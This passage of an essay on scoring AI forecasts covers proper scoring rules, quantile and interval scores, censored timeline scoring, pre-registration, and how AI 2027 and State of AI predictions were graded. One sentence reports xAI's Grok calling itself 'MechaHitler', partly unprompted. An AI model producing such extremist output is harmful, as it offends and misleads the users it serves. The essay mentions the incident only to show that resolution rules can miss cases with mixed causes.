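| Mean | | 0.2575 | 0.715 | 0.483 |
| Answering 50% every time | | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.500 |

Under both proper scores, the medians did slightly worse than answering 50% to every question. They did slightly better under absolute error, so using this improper rule would have reversed the ranking.

But three questions are too few to prove much. The 30% forecast accounts for most of the penalty, and if that question had resolved no, the mean Brier score would have been 0.124, about half that of the 50% strategy. Even if the three medians were exactly the right probabilities and the events were independent, the medians would still have a 40% chance of scoring worse than the 50% strategy. Their expected advantage would be only 0.024 per question, while luck would typically move the three-question average by about 0.084. It would take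 around 145 independent questions like these for the expected advantage to reach twice the typical effect of luck.

The three real questions were also not independent. They all concerned one company's models and its own assessments of them, so faster progress or a more cautious approach to ratings could have made yes more likely on all three.

A group's median forecast can also score better than its members typically do. If two people give 40% and 80% to an event that happens, their Brier scores are 0.36 and 0.04, with a mean of 0.20. Their average forecast, 60%, gets a better score of 0.16. MacKay explains that the shape of the scoring curve ensures that an average forecast scores at least as well as the individual forecasts do on average. A median often has a similar advantage, but it isn't guaranteed. The scores in the table therefore measure the combined forecast, not a typical respondent's.

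### Confident errors and rare events

The two rules differ most when something happens that a forecaster had almost ruled out:

| Probability of the event that happened | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 0.980 | 4.61 |
| 0.01% | 0.9998 | 9.21 |
| 0% | 1 | Infinite |

The Brier score cannot exceed 1, so it hardly separates a forecaster who gave 1% to an event that happened from one who gave it 0.01%. The log score has no upper limit, so a single event can ruin the record of a forecaster who called it impossible. MacKay compares that forecaster to a gambler who bets everything on the wrong outcome and can no longer play.

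The choice between the Brier score and the log score matters for forecasts of severe AI events, such as a catastrophe that kills many people, because forecasters often disagree about how small the probability is. If the true chance is 1%, a forecaster who says 0.01% has underestimated it by a factor of 100. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty for this error is about 0.0001, the same as for saying 51% when the true chance is 50%. Under the log score, the expected penalty for the first error is about 180 times as large as for the second.

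The choice of scoring rule can determine which forecaster scores better. Suppose two people forecast 20 possible AI incidents, and one of the incidents happens. The first forecaster gave each incident a 1% chance, and the second gave each 12%. The first has the better Brier score (0.049 against 0.052), but the second has the better log score (0.227 against 0.240). The actual frequency was 5%, so the first forecaster was closer in percentage points and the second was closer as a ratio.

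Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so the choice of rule should depend on what the forecasts are for. Bracher, Ray and colleagues suggest in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) that the log score may suit cases where a single misguided forecast would have severe consequences. That seems a good reason to use it for forecasts of catastrophes. An insurer who prices a 1% risk as 0.01% could go bankrupt, but pricing a 51% risk as 50% would make little difference.

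Organisers sometimes cap the log score to avoid infinite penalties, but this can make it improper. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast, shows that this happens if the scorer treats any probability below 0.1% as 0.1% only when the event occurs. A forecaster who says 0% then gets the same score as one who says 0.1% if the event occurs, and a slightly better score if it doesn't. Anyone who believes the chance is below about 0.27% gets the best expected score by reporting zero. A safer method is to replace any forecast below 0.1% with 0.1%, whether or not the event occurs. Forecasters who believe the chance is below 0.1% then lose nothing by reporting it honestly, although the score no longer distinguishes between forecasts below that limit.

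MacKay describes a proper score designed for rare events such as earthquakes. A forecaster who gives the event probability p scores 1 − p in every period, plus ln p (a negative number) if the event occurs. Raising p from one in a million to one in ten lowers the score in every period by about 0.1, but reduces the penalty when an earthquake occurs from 13.8 to 2.3.

No scoring rule can make up for a lack of events, however. If a catastrophe has a 1% chance each year, decades will probably pass without one, and in each of those years a forecast of 0.01% will score slightly better than a forecast of 1%.

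### Scoring forecasts of a number

The quantile loss, also called the pinball loss, scores each value in a quantile forecast separately. If the quantile's level is a (for example, 0.25), the forecast value is v and the result is y, the loss is

- a × (y − v) if the result is above the forecast
- (1 − a) × (v − y) if the result is at or below it.

For the 25% quantile, each point of overestimation adds three times as much to the penalty as a point of underestimation, so the forecaster should choose a low value. Raising v slightly increases the penalty by 1 − a per point when the result is lower than v, and reduces it by a per point when the result is higher. These effects balance when the forecaster thinks the chance of a result below v is a, which is the definition of the a-quantile.

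Suppose that early in 2025 someone had forecast the year's best FrontierMath score in LEAP's format, giving 30%, 45% and 60% as the quantiles. The actual best score was 40.7%.

| Quantile | Forecast | Calculation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 30 | 0.25 × (40.7 − 30) | 2.675 |
| 50% | 45 | 0.50 × (45 − 40.7) | 2.150 |
| 75% | 60 | 0.25 × (60 − 40.7) | 4.825 |
| Mean | | | 3.217 |

A narrower forecast of 35, 45 and 55 would have had a mean loss of 2.38, because the result was still inside the range. A forecaster whose middle estimate was 52 would have done worse with a narrow forecast of 50, 52 and 54 (a loss of 5.32) than with a wider one of 37, 52 and 67 (4.38).

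At the 50% level, the quantile loss is half the absolute error, so absolute error is a sound way to score the median of a numerical forecast. It is improper for probabilities because it leads forecasters to report their median, and the median of an outcome that can only be 0 or 1 is also 0 or 1. Squared error leads forecasters to report their mean, which for such an outcome is the probability that it equals 1.

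Bracher and colleagues describe an interval score that can be applied to the 80% ranges some AI Digest respondents gave. The score is the width of the range plus, if the result falls outside it, ten times the distance to the nearest end. Lower scores are better. With actual revenue of $30.4 billion, a range of $10–25 billion would score 15 + 10 × 5.4 = 69, and a range of $10–40 billion would score 30. Counting how many ranges contain the answer is easier to game, because a forecaster can reach exactly 80% by giving absurdly wide ranges on eight questions and absurdly narrow ones on two.

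The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) assesses a complete distribution. For every possible threshold z, the distribution gives a probability F(z) that the result will be at or below z. Once the result y is known, each of these probabilities has a Brier score, and the CRPS adds them all up:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[y ≤ z])² dz,

where 1[y ≤ z] is 1 if the result is at or below z and 0 otherwise. The answer is in the same units as the forecast. Someone who thinks every FrontierMath score between 20% and 60% equally likely gets a CRPS of 3.3 points if the result is 40%. A forecaster who names a single number gets the absolute error, so naming 45% would score 5. The CRPS is also twice the quantile loss averaged over all quantiles. Doubling the 3.217 in the table gives 6.4 points, a rough estimate based on only three of them.

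The log score also works for complete distributions. It uses only the height of the probability curve at the result, not how close the rest of the curve is to it, which can matter when the result is a big surprise. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count that turns out to be 190. One has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, and the other has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27. The first gets the better log score because it is wider and gives 190 a slightly higher probability. The second does better on an approximation of the CRPS because it is closer to 190. They argue that the second would have been more useful to a hospital deciding how many beds to prepare.

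### Percentage points, logarithms and log-odds

The quantile loss and CRPS depend on the scale used to measure errors. In percentage points, a rise from 10% to 20% is the same size as one from 80% to 90%. On a logarithmic scale, which measures ratios, the first rise is a doubling and the second is small. The log-odds scale, ln(s / (1 − s)) where s is the fraction of problems solved, measures changes in the ratio of solved to unsolved problems, so moving from 98% to 99% is a large step because it halves the number of failures.

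The scales can disagree about which of two forecasts was closer. The results below are from the survey, and the forecasts are invented:

| Result | Forecast | Error in points | Error in logarithms | Error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, 40.7% | 27% | **13.7** | 0.41 | **0.62** |
| | 59% | 18.3 | **0.37** | 0.74 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 80.9% | 72% | 8.9 | 0.117 | **0.50** |
| | 89% | **8.1** | **0.095** | 0.65 |

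(Bold marks the smaller error.)

Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) note in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* that the quantile loss stays proper on any scale that preserves the order of the values, because the median of the logarithm is the logarithm of the median. Being proper therefore does not settle which scale to use. Means do not have this property, so question writers should state the scale when they ask for an "expected" score.

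Logarithms suit revenue, which tends to grow by multiples, and log-odds suit benchmarks close to their maximum. Log-odds are undefined for scores of exactly 0% or 100%, and for scores above 100%, as on RE-Bench, where the best AI score was 1.13. With the log score of a complete distribution, the choice of scale doesn't affect the ranking, because changing the scale adds the same amount to everyone's score on a question.

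Scale matters even more when scores from several questions are averaged. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* notes that the CRPS usually grows with the size of the quantity, so questions with large numbers dominate the average. It proposes transforming both forecasts and outcomes before scoring. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast missed revenue by $14.4 billion and public concern by about 1.4 percentage points. The miss on public concern was larger as a ratio, since the forecast was 3.2 times the result, while actual revenue was 1.9 times the forecast.

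### Scoring dates that have not arrived

Many AI forecasts are distributions over dates, and people want to assess them before every event has happened. Scoring only the events that have already occurred favours people who predicted early dates.

Suppose two people forecast when ten AI milestones will arrive, both assuming a constant hazard. The first gives each milestone a median of two years, and the second gives each a median of ten. The first therefore gives each milestone a 65% chance of arriving within three years, and the second gives it 19%. After three years, two of the ten have arrived. On those two, the first forecaster's mean Brier score is 0.125 and the second's is 0.660. On all ten, the first scores 0.359 and the second 0.160. The first forecaster expected six or seven milestones to arrive by then, and looks good only when the scorer leaves out the eight that had not arrived.

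Taggart and colleagues show the same bias in a simulation of 10,000 products that eventually fail. One forecaster knows part of what determines each failure date and is right about the remaining uncertainty. Another has the same information but expects failures too early. After four months, about 21% of the products have failed. On those products alone, the forecaster who expects early failures has the better CRPS, 0.237 against 0.315, even though the other's forecasts are the best possible with that information.

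The solution is to choose a scoring date T in advance and give every forecast a score on that date, whether or not the event has happened. F(t) is now the stated probability that the event happens by time t. The log score becomes

- −ln f(t) if the event happened at time t before T, where f is the height of the probability curve
- −ln(1 − F(T)) if it has not happened by T.

If the milestone has not arrived after three years, the first forecaster above receives a penalty of 1.04 and the second receives 0.21. If it arrives after exactly two years, the penalties are 1.75 and 2.81.

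The CRPS needs a similar change, so that it adds up the Brier scores only for thresholds before T. For the milestone that has not arrived, the first forecaster then scores 0.53 years and the second 0.04. The cut-off must also apply to events that have happened. Some researchers use the full CRPS for those events and the shortened version for the rest, but this combination is not proper. In the simulation, it again gave the better score to the forecaster who expected early failures. When the cut-off was applied to every product at six months, the better forecaster won, 0.232 to 0.275.

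These scores use only the probabilities for dates before T, so they also work for people who think the event may never happen. For example, someone who gave the median answers to LEAP's AGI question would be scored in 2039 on a forecast of 20% (a quarter of 80%).

Single dates are harder to score. A median can be scored if the scorer replaces any date after T, forecast or actual, with T. If T is the start of 2029 and the event has not happened, a median of January 2027 is already at least two years too early and has a quantile loss of 1. A median of 2031 has a loss of 0 so far. Mean dates cannot be scored properly in this way, since two forecasts can be identical before T but differ about later decades, and so have different means. Taggart and colleagues add that no scoring rule reliably makes it best to report the mode, even once all the dates are known. This is a problem for anyone who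 wants to score a "most likely year", such as the one in *AI 2027*.

Early rankings of forecasters can also change as more events occur. In the simulation, one forecaster had good information but expected failures too late, while another knew less but had no bias. The first had the better score at six months (0.380 against 0.440), but the second had the better score at twelve (0.920 against 0.943). Similarly, scoring AI timeline forecasts in 2027 measures how well people judged the years up to 2027, and someone who did well on those could still be badly wrong about the 2030s.

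## Fixing the scoring rules before the outcome is known

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) predicted that coding agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. Graders later disagreed about the result. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the prediction with a best score of 74.5%, from Anthropic's Opus 4.1, and calls progress "surprisingly slow". *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) gives 80% for the same model in August and 82% for a newer one in late September, and calls the prediction "remarkably close".

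Developers often publish one score for single attempts and a higher one for picking the best of several attempts, which probably explains the gap between 74.5% and 80%. The choice of score greatly affects the measured progress. The scenario needed a rise of 13 points, from 72% to 85%. Reaching 74.5% covers 19% of that rise, and reaching 80% covers 62%.

Pre-registration means publishing forecasts and the rules for judging them, with a date, before anyone knows the outcomes. Many forecasters publish the forecasts but not the rules. *AI 2027* had a date and a number, so nobody could change the prediction afterwards, but graders could still choose which score to compare it with.

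### What to register besides the forecast

A registration of the judging method should settle eight things:

- The source: whose figure counts, and which one if the source publishes several.
- The date of reading: the day on which the resolver looks at the source, since publishers revise their figures.
- The scoring rule, such as the Brier score or the quantile loss.
- The scale, such as percentage points or logarithms. Todd concludes that AI company leaders were only a little too optimistic, because what they expected within six months took six to 18. An error of up to a factor of three is small on some scales and large on others.
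- The weights: how much each question counts towards an overall result.
- Missing and unclear cases: what happens if a source disappears, a forecaster skips a question or the evidence is mixed.
- The judge, and who decides if someone objects.
- The analysis: which result will be the headline, and what the organisers will compare it with.

### How honest choices can tilt a verdict

Psychologists found in their own field that leaving such choices open can produce false results. In *False-Positive Psychology* (2011), Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn simulated studies in which there was no real effect. A standard test should wrongly detect an effect in 5% of them. When the simulated researchers could choose between two outcome measures, add participants, adjust for sex and drop an experimental condition, 61% of the studies produced at least one false positive.

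The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken argue in *The Garden of Forking Paths* (2013) that researchers can tilt a result even when they run only one analysis, just as they can by trying several. If they choose the analysis after seeing the data, they might have chosen a different one had the data come out differently. Each decision can seem obvious at the time, so they can tilt the result without intending to deceive.

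Graders of forecasts face the same kind of choice, even when they agree on every verdict. *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* (2026) follows 53 predictions from the scenario. It lists 27 as confirmed, ahead or on track, 4 as behind, 13 as "emerging" and 9 as not yet testable. A reader could defend any of three overall figures based on these counts. The tracker's headline figure is 27 out of 53, or 51%. Leaving out the predictions that are not yet testable raises it to 61%, and leaving out the emerging ones as well raises it to 87%.

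### Grading AI 2027

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario's predictions for 2025. It expressed each numerical result as a pace, where 100% means that events moved as fast as the scenario predicted. It grouped the predictions into categories and combined the category results, which gave an overall pace of 58–66%. Without the grouping, the 15 individual predictions had a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%.

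The choice affects what the grading implies about the future. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. The table stretches that schedule, starting from the scenario's publication in April 2025. This calculation assumes a constant pace and original dates of January and December 2027 for the two events.

| Method of combining predictions | Pace | Coding fully automated | Superintelligence |
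|---|---|---|---|
| By category, lowest result | 58% | April 2028 | November 2029 |
| By category, highest result | 66% | November 2027 | April 2029 |
| Mean of single predictions | 75% | August 2027 | October 2028 |
| Median of single predictions | 84% | May 2027 | June 2028 |

The same 15 results therefore give dates for superintelligence that are 17 months apart. (The AI Futures Project used a pace of 65%, then moved its dates back by another six to twelve months because it expected growth in computing power and staff to slow.)

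The project explains its choice in a footnote. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so a simple average would give that topic nearly half the weight. The forecasters are less uncertain about how much computing power companies will have than about how capable it will make AI, and they can track capabilities directly.

The 15 predictions averaged 75%, and the project found the seven about computing power mostly on pace. If those seven averaged 100%, the other eight must have averaged only 53%. If the seven averaged 90%, the other eight averaged 62%. Grouping by category lowers the overall pace mainly because it gives less weight to the computing power predictions, which did best.

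The reason seems sound if the aim is to forecast when AI will reach a given capability. A statistical argument also supports it. Predictions about computing power tend to succeed or fail together, so seven of them provide much less evidence than seven independent predictions would. But the reason is weaker if the aim is to measure the scenario's accuracy, since its authors chose to make those seven predictions and got most of them roughly right.

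Grouping by category also has a weakness. A category with one or two predictions can count as much as one with seven, so any error in a small category has a large effect. One graded quantity was how much AI speeds up AI software research, which nobody can observe directly. The graders put its pace at about 17%, although they had not seen much less improvement than they expected. According to the AI Futures Project, a study published after the scenario led them to lower their estimate of the speed-up in early 2025, so by the end of the year the speed-up had only reached the level they had originally assumed for the start of the year.

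It's hard to say which result the graders would have preferred. The lower figure makes their scenario look less accurate, which suggests that they weren't favoring it. But during 2025 they had come to expect slower AI progress, and the lower figure fitted that view. If they had registered the weights in April 2025, nobody would need to consider their motives. They published both results and a spreadsheet of every prediction, so readers can apply their own weights.

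In one case, it was unclear which version of a forecast to score. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. On tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, progress was at 104% of the pace in a central run of the model behind *AI 2027*. But the graph published with the scenario contained an error, and progress was only 66% as fast as the line on that graph. A rule to score forecasts as published, including any mistakes, would have given 66%. That rule seems better, because readers could see the graph but could not know what it was meant to show.

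In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the estimated pace to roughly 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. By then they had also dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025, left out a prediction about a Chinese company's computing power for lack of data, and split the speed-up in AI research into public and internal estimates. Dropping expired predictions makes sense for estimating where AI stands now, but one of them, the SWE-bench prediction, had been far behind pace, so some of the increase may come from removing it. Grading the February list again in August would have shown how much of the increase was real.

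By November, people were using single measures to reach opposite conclusions about the scenario. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the speed-up in AI progress due to AI itself was five months ahead of the scenario. Eleven days later, Naam (2026) calculated in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the scenario's task lengths were more than 100 times those that OpenAI and Google had found in their own internal work. Both measures are relevant, but the scenario had no rule for how much weight to give each.

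### What a hit rate means without probabilities

The State of AI Report (2026) is an annual review of the field by the investor Nathan Benaich and colleagues. Since 2018, each edition has ended with predictions for the next twelve months. The team has graded 69 of them as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its success rate is 48% if only full hits count, or 57% if partial hits count as half.

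The team never attached probabilities to these predictions, so neither figure can show whether it was overconfident. If it privately gave each prediction a 50% chance, a 48% hit rate is almost exactly what it should have expected. If it gave each one 80%, it was badly overconfident, and if it gave each one 20%, it was far too cautious. With partial hits counted as misses, the mean Brier scores at 50%, 80% and 20% would be 0.25, 0.35 and 0.33, respectively.

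A hit rate also depends on how difficult the predictions were. The team points out that most were about unlikely events, and that it could easily have scored better by predicting that nothing unusual would happen. But some of the hits were predictions of little change, such as that rivals would not weaken NVIDIA's market position and that global AI governance would remain mostly voluntary. If a well-informed outsider would have given each prediction a 20% chance, they would have expected about 14 hits, and 33 is an excellent result. At 60% each, they would have expected about 41, and 33 is poor. Without probabilities recorded at the time, we can only guess how impressive the record is.

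The treatment of partial hits matters most in the latest results. The team defines a partial hit as a prediction that got the direction right but failed a specific condition. The rate of full hits fell from 50% for predictions made in 2024 to 20% for those made in 2025. With half credit for partial hits, the score fell only from 60% to 45%, because half of the 2025 predictions were partial hits. The team grades its own predictions and warns readers to be especially suspicious of its partial-hit verdicts.

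The State of AI Report publishes a reason for every verdict, so readers can check how consistently it applied the definition. The full list, in *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), includes a prediction that a small image-recognition model would match the leading model's 90.88% accuracy with a tenth of the parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The best candidate missed both conditions, reaching 89.53% with about a fifth of the parameters, but the team counted a hit. In an earlier year, the team had predicted at least five new start-ups in quantum machine learning, found about four, and counted a partial hit.

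Other verdicts depended on choices about wording and timing. The team says it never edits a prediction after publishing it, but a note beside one hit records that the next edition broadened "acquires" an AI chip company to "acquires or builds" one. Another prediction was that opposition to data centres would sway some US elections in 2026. The team graded this as a partial hit before the November vote. A rule against giving verdicts before the event would have kept this prediction open.

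None of these examples changes the totals much. Regrading the image-recognition prediction, for instance, lowers the rate of full hits from 48% to 46%. The team's loose wording of some predictions is a more serious problem. For example, the full text of one of its nine predictions for the coming year is "AGI 2027."

### Scoring early, and in spirit

In January 2026, Cotra gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to do each of five tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each of five harder ones. Cotra registered the predictions on Planned Obsolescence with a deadline of 11:59 pm Pacific time on 31 December, but scored all ten in mid-August, more than four months early (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

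| Area | Task given about 80% | Status in August | Task given about 20% | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Win at Slay the Spire 2 as often as a top player | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Close | Make a film of festival standard, over ten minutes long | Not done |
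| Game design | Make a simple visual novel with two hours of play | Probably done | Make an excellent text adventure or visual novel | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper that a top journal or conference could publish | Unclear |

Cotra's impression was that AI was reaching the tasks 30–50% faster than predicted, but a simple count is less clear. The probabilities imply that AI should complete about five of the ten tasks by the deadline. By mid-August, 60% of the forecast period had passed, so about three tasks should have been done if the chances had built up evenly. AI had clearly done two, and the visual novel and the mathematics paper were uncertain. AI therefore looks slower than predicted, on schedule or faster, depending on whether the judge counts neither, one or both of them.

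The reason for scoring early can also affect the result. Cotra returned to the list after a run of news about AI proving theorems. People are more likely to check a forecast after something striking has happened, so they tend to score AI progress when it looks fast. Statisticians call this problem optional stopping. If researchers apply a test with a 5% false alarm rate after each of ten equal batches of data and stop at the first positive result, they will get a false alarm about 19% of the time.

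Early scores can still be useful. Someone making a decision about AI in August should use what they know then, and any task AI has already done will still count as done at the deadline. But AI could still do the remaining tasks by the deadline, so an early score should not replace the final one.

The mathematics paper was the hardest case to resolve. Cotra initially decided that AI had clearly beaten the prediction, and said so on X. Several people replied that AI systems could not yet explain their results well enough to write the paper on their own. Cotra then called the case ambiguous, but felt that the prediction had been "beaten in spirit" because it had been mainly about the mathematics. Cotra may well have meant that in January, but the registered task was to write a publishable paper, and other people could only compare their own forecasts with the registered wording. If ten questions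 are each forecast at 80% or 20%, this one ruling changes the mean Brier score by 0.06. That is a large change, since a forecaster whose probabilities were exactly right would expect a mean of 0.16.

Appeals to the spirit of a prediction can justify very generous scoring. The State of AI team predicted that investment in humanoid robots would trail off, but it rose from $1.4 billion to $3 billion. *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions* (2025) jokes that this might "spiritually" count as a success because investment had only doubled, though the team itself recorded a miss.

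Wording can also shift by accident. Cotra's January task was to match a top player at Slay the Spire 2. In August it was to match a top player who had been playing for 50 hours, which is presumably easier. AI fell well short of both standards, so the change didn't affect the verdict, but it could have if a system had met only the August one.

Cotra had already revisited another of the forecasts in early March. The January forecast for the longest coding task that AI could complete half the time had a median of 24 hours and a range of 15 to 40 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra judged this much too low after METR estimated about 12 hours for a model released in February. The estimate's 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks hard enough to test the model. Cotra's conclusion, which relied on the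 trend and on other examples of long projects, was probably right. But the estimate alone could not have shown whether the forecast was too low, because its confidence interval was wider than the whole forecast range.

### Safeguards already in use

Some organisers limit their own influence over the results. Lifland was anonymous on the AI Digest leaderboard, so a favourable ruling could not bring Lifland public credit. Conflicts of interest were still possible, because three of Lifland's colleagues at the AI Futures Project were listed by name, two of them in the top 20. A resolver with no ties to any forecaster would be safer.

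Another approach is to make choices before seeing their effect. When Lifland and colleagues updated their forecasting model in August 2026, they tried to choose its inputs without looking at the dates it would produce. They reported one exception, that Lifland had first looked at the results of a simpler version. Graders could similarly fix each category's weight before anyone fills in the outcomes.

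Public records make it easier to spot scoring choices that people made after the outcome was known. The independent *AI 2027* tracker has a page for each prediction, with the evidence for and against it, a revision history and a note of what would change the verdict. AI agents gather the evidence, and a person approves every change of status.

Cotra also used AI models as judges, and their disagreements show why a registration should name the model and its instructions. Fable rated it likely that AI had organised a birthday party somewhere without anyone documenting it, while Sol rated it unlikely. Fable at first counted the four-minute video as done, but when Cotra asked for specific examples, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming.

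### Rules that score the wrong thing

A common objection to fixed rules is that they can force a judge to give a verdict everyone knows is misleading. *AI 2027* used a survey question to measure how important the public thinks AI is, and its prediction on that measure became its largest error. Lifland and colleagues say AI is much more prominent than a year earlier, though the survey does not show it, and wonder whether they should have chosen a better measure.

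A measure proposed after the outcome is known, such as a survey, may be better than the registered one. However, people mostly look for a better measure after a result that surprises them, and rarely question a result that agrees with their forecast. If judges replace only the measures that produced bad scores, the overall record will improve even if the forecasts were no better. It is fairer to publish the registered score alongside a clearly labelled score using the new measure.

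Forecasters also cannot register forecasts for benchmarks that do not exist yet, and AI changes quickly enough to make existing rules obsolete. OpenAI dropped one of its risk categories during the AI Digest survey, and METR revised its set of coding tasks before the AI Futures Project graded its scenario.

Forecasters can plan for much of this by registering fallback clauses. Cotra's January list had several. If an AI had trained on guides to Slay the Spire 2, a similar game released later would take its place. If the cost limit was ambiguous, the AI could spend about as much as a person would be paid for the same task. If a test was too expensive to run, friends who understood current AI would give their best judgement. The last clause would have been stronger if it had named the friends.

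Fallback clauses cannot cover everything. *AI 2027* predicted that AI products in 2025 would have no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, and a footnote excluded anything that users had deliberately prompted. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler", partly because of users' prompts and partly on its own. The footnote addressed prompting but did not cover incidents with mixed causes, and the AI Futures Project left the case undecided. A registration therefore also needs a named judge for situations that nobody foresaw.

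### A specimen registration

The invented forecast below shows what a short registration could look like. Epoch AI (2026) publishes an estimate of the computing capacity of the largest known AI data centre, measured in equivalents of NVIDIA's H100 chip. In November 2026 the estimate was 1.5 million.

| Item | Registered before 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|
| Question | What capacity will Epoch AI's trends page show for the largest known AI data centre at noon UTC on 31 January 2028? |
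| Forecast | 25% quantile: 2.5 million H100 equivalents. 50%: 3.5 million. 75%: 5 million. |
| Conditions | None. The forecast allows for the chance of a deliberate slowdown. |
| Source and reading | The resolver reads the page at the stated time and saves a copy. Later revisions do not count. |
| Scoring rule and scale | Mean quantile loss, using natural logarithms of the capacity. Lower is better. |
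| Weight | In a larger set, each category counts equally, and all questions about computing power form one category. |
| Missing or unclear figures | If the page is unavailable, the resolver tries daily for 14 days. If the figure is a range, its midpoint counts. If the unit has changed, Epoch AI's own conversion applies. If there is still no figure, the resolver annuls the question. |
| Incomplete forecasts | Organisers leave out anyone who gives fewer than three quantiles, and report how many they left out. |
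| Judge | A named person who has made no forecast and has no ties to Epoch AI or any forecaster. A second named person decides objections made within 14 days. |
| Early scoring | None. Organisers label any comment before the reading date as provisional. |
| Analysis | The headline compares the forecast's loss with that of a no-change forecast, which gives 1.5 million for all three quantiles. Organisers label anything else as unregistered. |

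A worked example helps prevent arguments about the formula. If the page shows 3 million, the losses for the three quantiles are 0.25 × ln(3/2.5), 0.5 × ln(3.5/3) and 0.25 × ln(5/3). Their mean is 0.083, compared with 0.347 for the no-change forecast.

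## Deciding what happened: resolvers, ambiguous cases and cancelled questions

Even when organisers have fixed every rule in advance, someone still has to find the answer. A resolver usually works through four steps:

1. Find the source that the criteria name, or the fallback if that source has gone.
2. Check that the figure or event meets the criteria.
3. Deal with revisions, and with sources that disagree.
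4. Declare an outcome or annul the question.

### Finding a figure and checking it

Sometimes the source needed to resolve a question does not exist yet. One LEAP question is what share of papers in physics, materials science and medicine will be "AI-engaged" in 2030. Researchers at Harvard and the University of Chicago had measured this for earlier years by searching abstracts for AI keywords. According to Murphy and colleagues, the Forecasting Research Institute will repeat the study, or pay someone to, if nobody has published a new version by 31 January 2031. But the keyword list isn't public, so the institute may have to rebuild it, and more papers would count as AI-engaged if the new list were longer.

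Forecasters therefore have to predict what the source will do as well as what AI will do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who helps run LEAP, discusses a LEAP question about what share of US ride-hailing trips would be in vehicles that meet Level 4 of a standard scale for self-driving. The starting figure of 0.27% covered only Waymo, which publishes its data fairly openly. Mayland had to consider whether Tesla, Uber and Lyft would do the same, and whether the definition of Level 4 might change.

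In the 2025 AI Digest survey, the figure for RE-Bench was based on incomplete results. A system's RE-Bench score is its average across seven machine-learning problems, but the resolution of 1.13 was the average for Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of them. Its overall score would have been 0.98 if it had averaged 0.6 on the other two, or 1.24 if it had averaged 1.5. The problems also have different maximum scores, so the highest possible average is 1.82 on all seven but anywhere from 1.54 to 2.03 on five, depending on which two are missing. Epoch AI adds that two other leading models might have scored higher than Gemini if anyone had tested them.

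Using the incomplete figure was reasonable, since the alternative was to throw away a question that had a fairly good answer. But the median forecast of 1.1 was probably less accurate than it looks next to 1.13.

For the survey's OSWorld question, Epoch AI first published a best score of 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%. The correction doubled the error of the median forecast, 60%, from 6.3 to 12.6 points. The appendix of Epoch AI's article still gives the old figure, so two readers could score the same forecast against different outcomes.

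Resolvers need a rule for later changes to a source. Using a correction gives a better answer to the original question if the source had overlooked a result that met the criteria. But if the source regrades old results with a new method, using the new figures would score forecasters on a measure that did not exist when they answered. Ignoring all later changes is simple, but it can leave a known mistake uncorrected. A compromise is to accept corrections of mistakes for a stated period, such as 60 days, and then close the question permanently.

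The out-of-date revenue figure on the survey form did not affect the resolution, because the question asked what revenue would be at the end of 2025. If it had asked by what factor revenue would grow, the resolver would have had to choose between 6.5 (from the $4.7 billion on the form) and 4.8 (from the true figure of about $6.4 billion).

LEAP had a similar problem with its question on AI-assisted work. Respondents saw a starting figure of 2% of US work hours, but the researchers who produced it later revised their estimate to a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. The median forecast for 2030, 18%, is nine times the original figure and about four times the revised midpoint, so it is safer to ask for a level than for growth.

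### Why cancelling a question is not neutral

The AI Digest organisers cancelled their question on OpenAI's persuasion rating after the company dropped that category in April 2025. A strict resolver could have answered no, since OpenAI never raised the rating.

The median forecast was 40%. This table shows how each ruling would have affected the median's mean Brier score across the survey's questions on risk ratings:

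| Ruling on persuasion | Questions scored | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Annulled | 3 | 0.258 |
| Yes | 4 | 0.283 |
| No | 4 | 0.233 |

With the question annulled, the median forecast scored slightly worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 50%, but it would have scored better if the resolver had answered no.

A good argument for annulling the question is that most people were presumably forecasting how persuasive OpenAI's models would become, and OpenAI's decision to stop rating persuasion is weak evidence of that. But Epoch AI found that some respondents had considered OpenAI's incentives when forecasting its ratings. Anyone who gave a low probability because they expected OpenAI to avoid a high rating got no credit for it.

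The possibility of annulment also changes the best forecast to submit. If annulled questions don't count, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the chance of a yes given that the question isn't annulled. Suppose someone thinks there is a 40% chance that a model will deserve a high rating, but that in half of those cases the company will drop the rating category, which annuls the question. They then expect a yes with 20% probability, a no with 60% and an annulment with 20%, so their best report is 20 / (20 + 60), or 25%.

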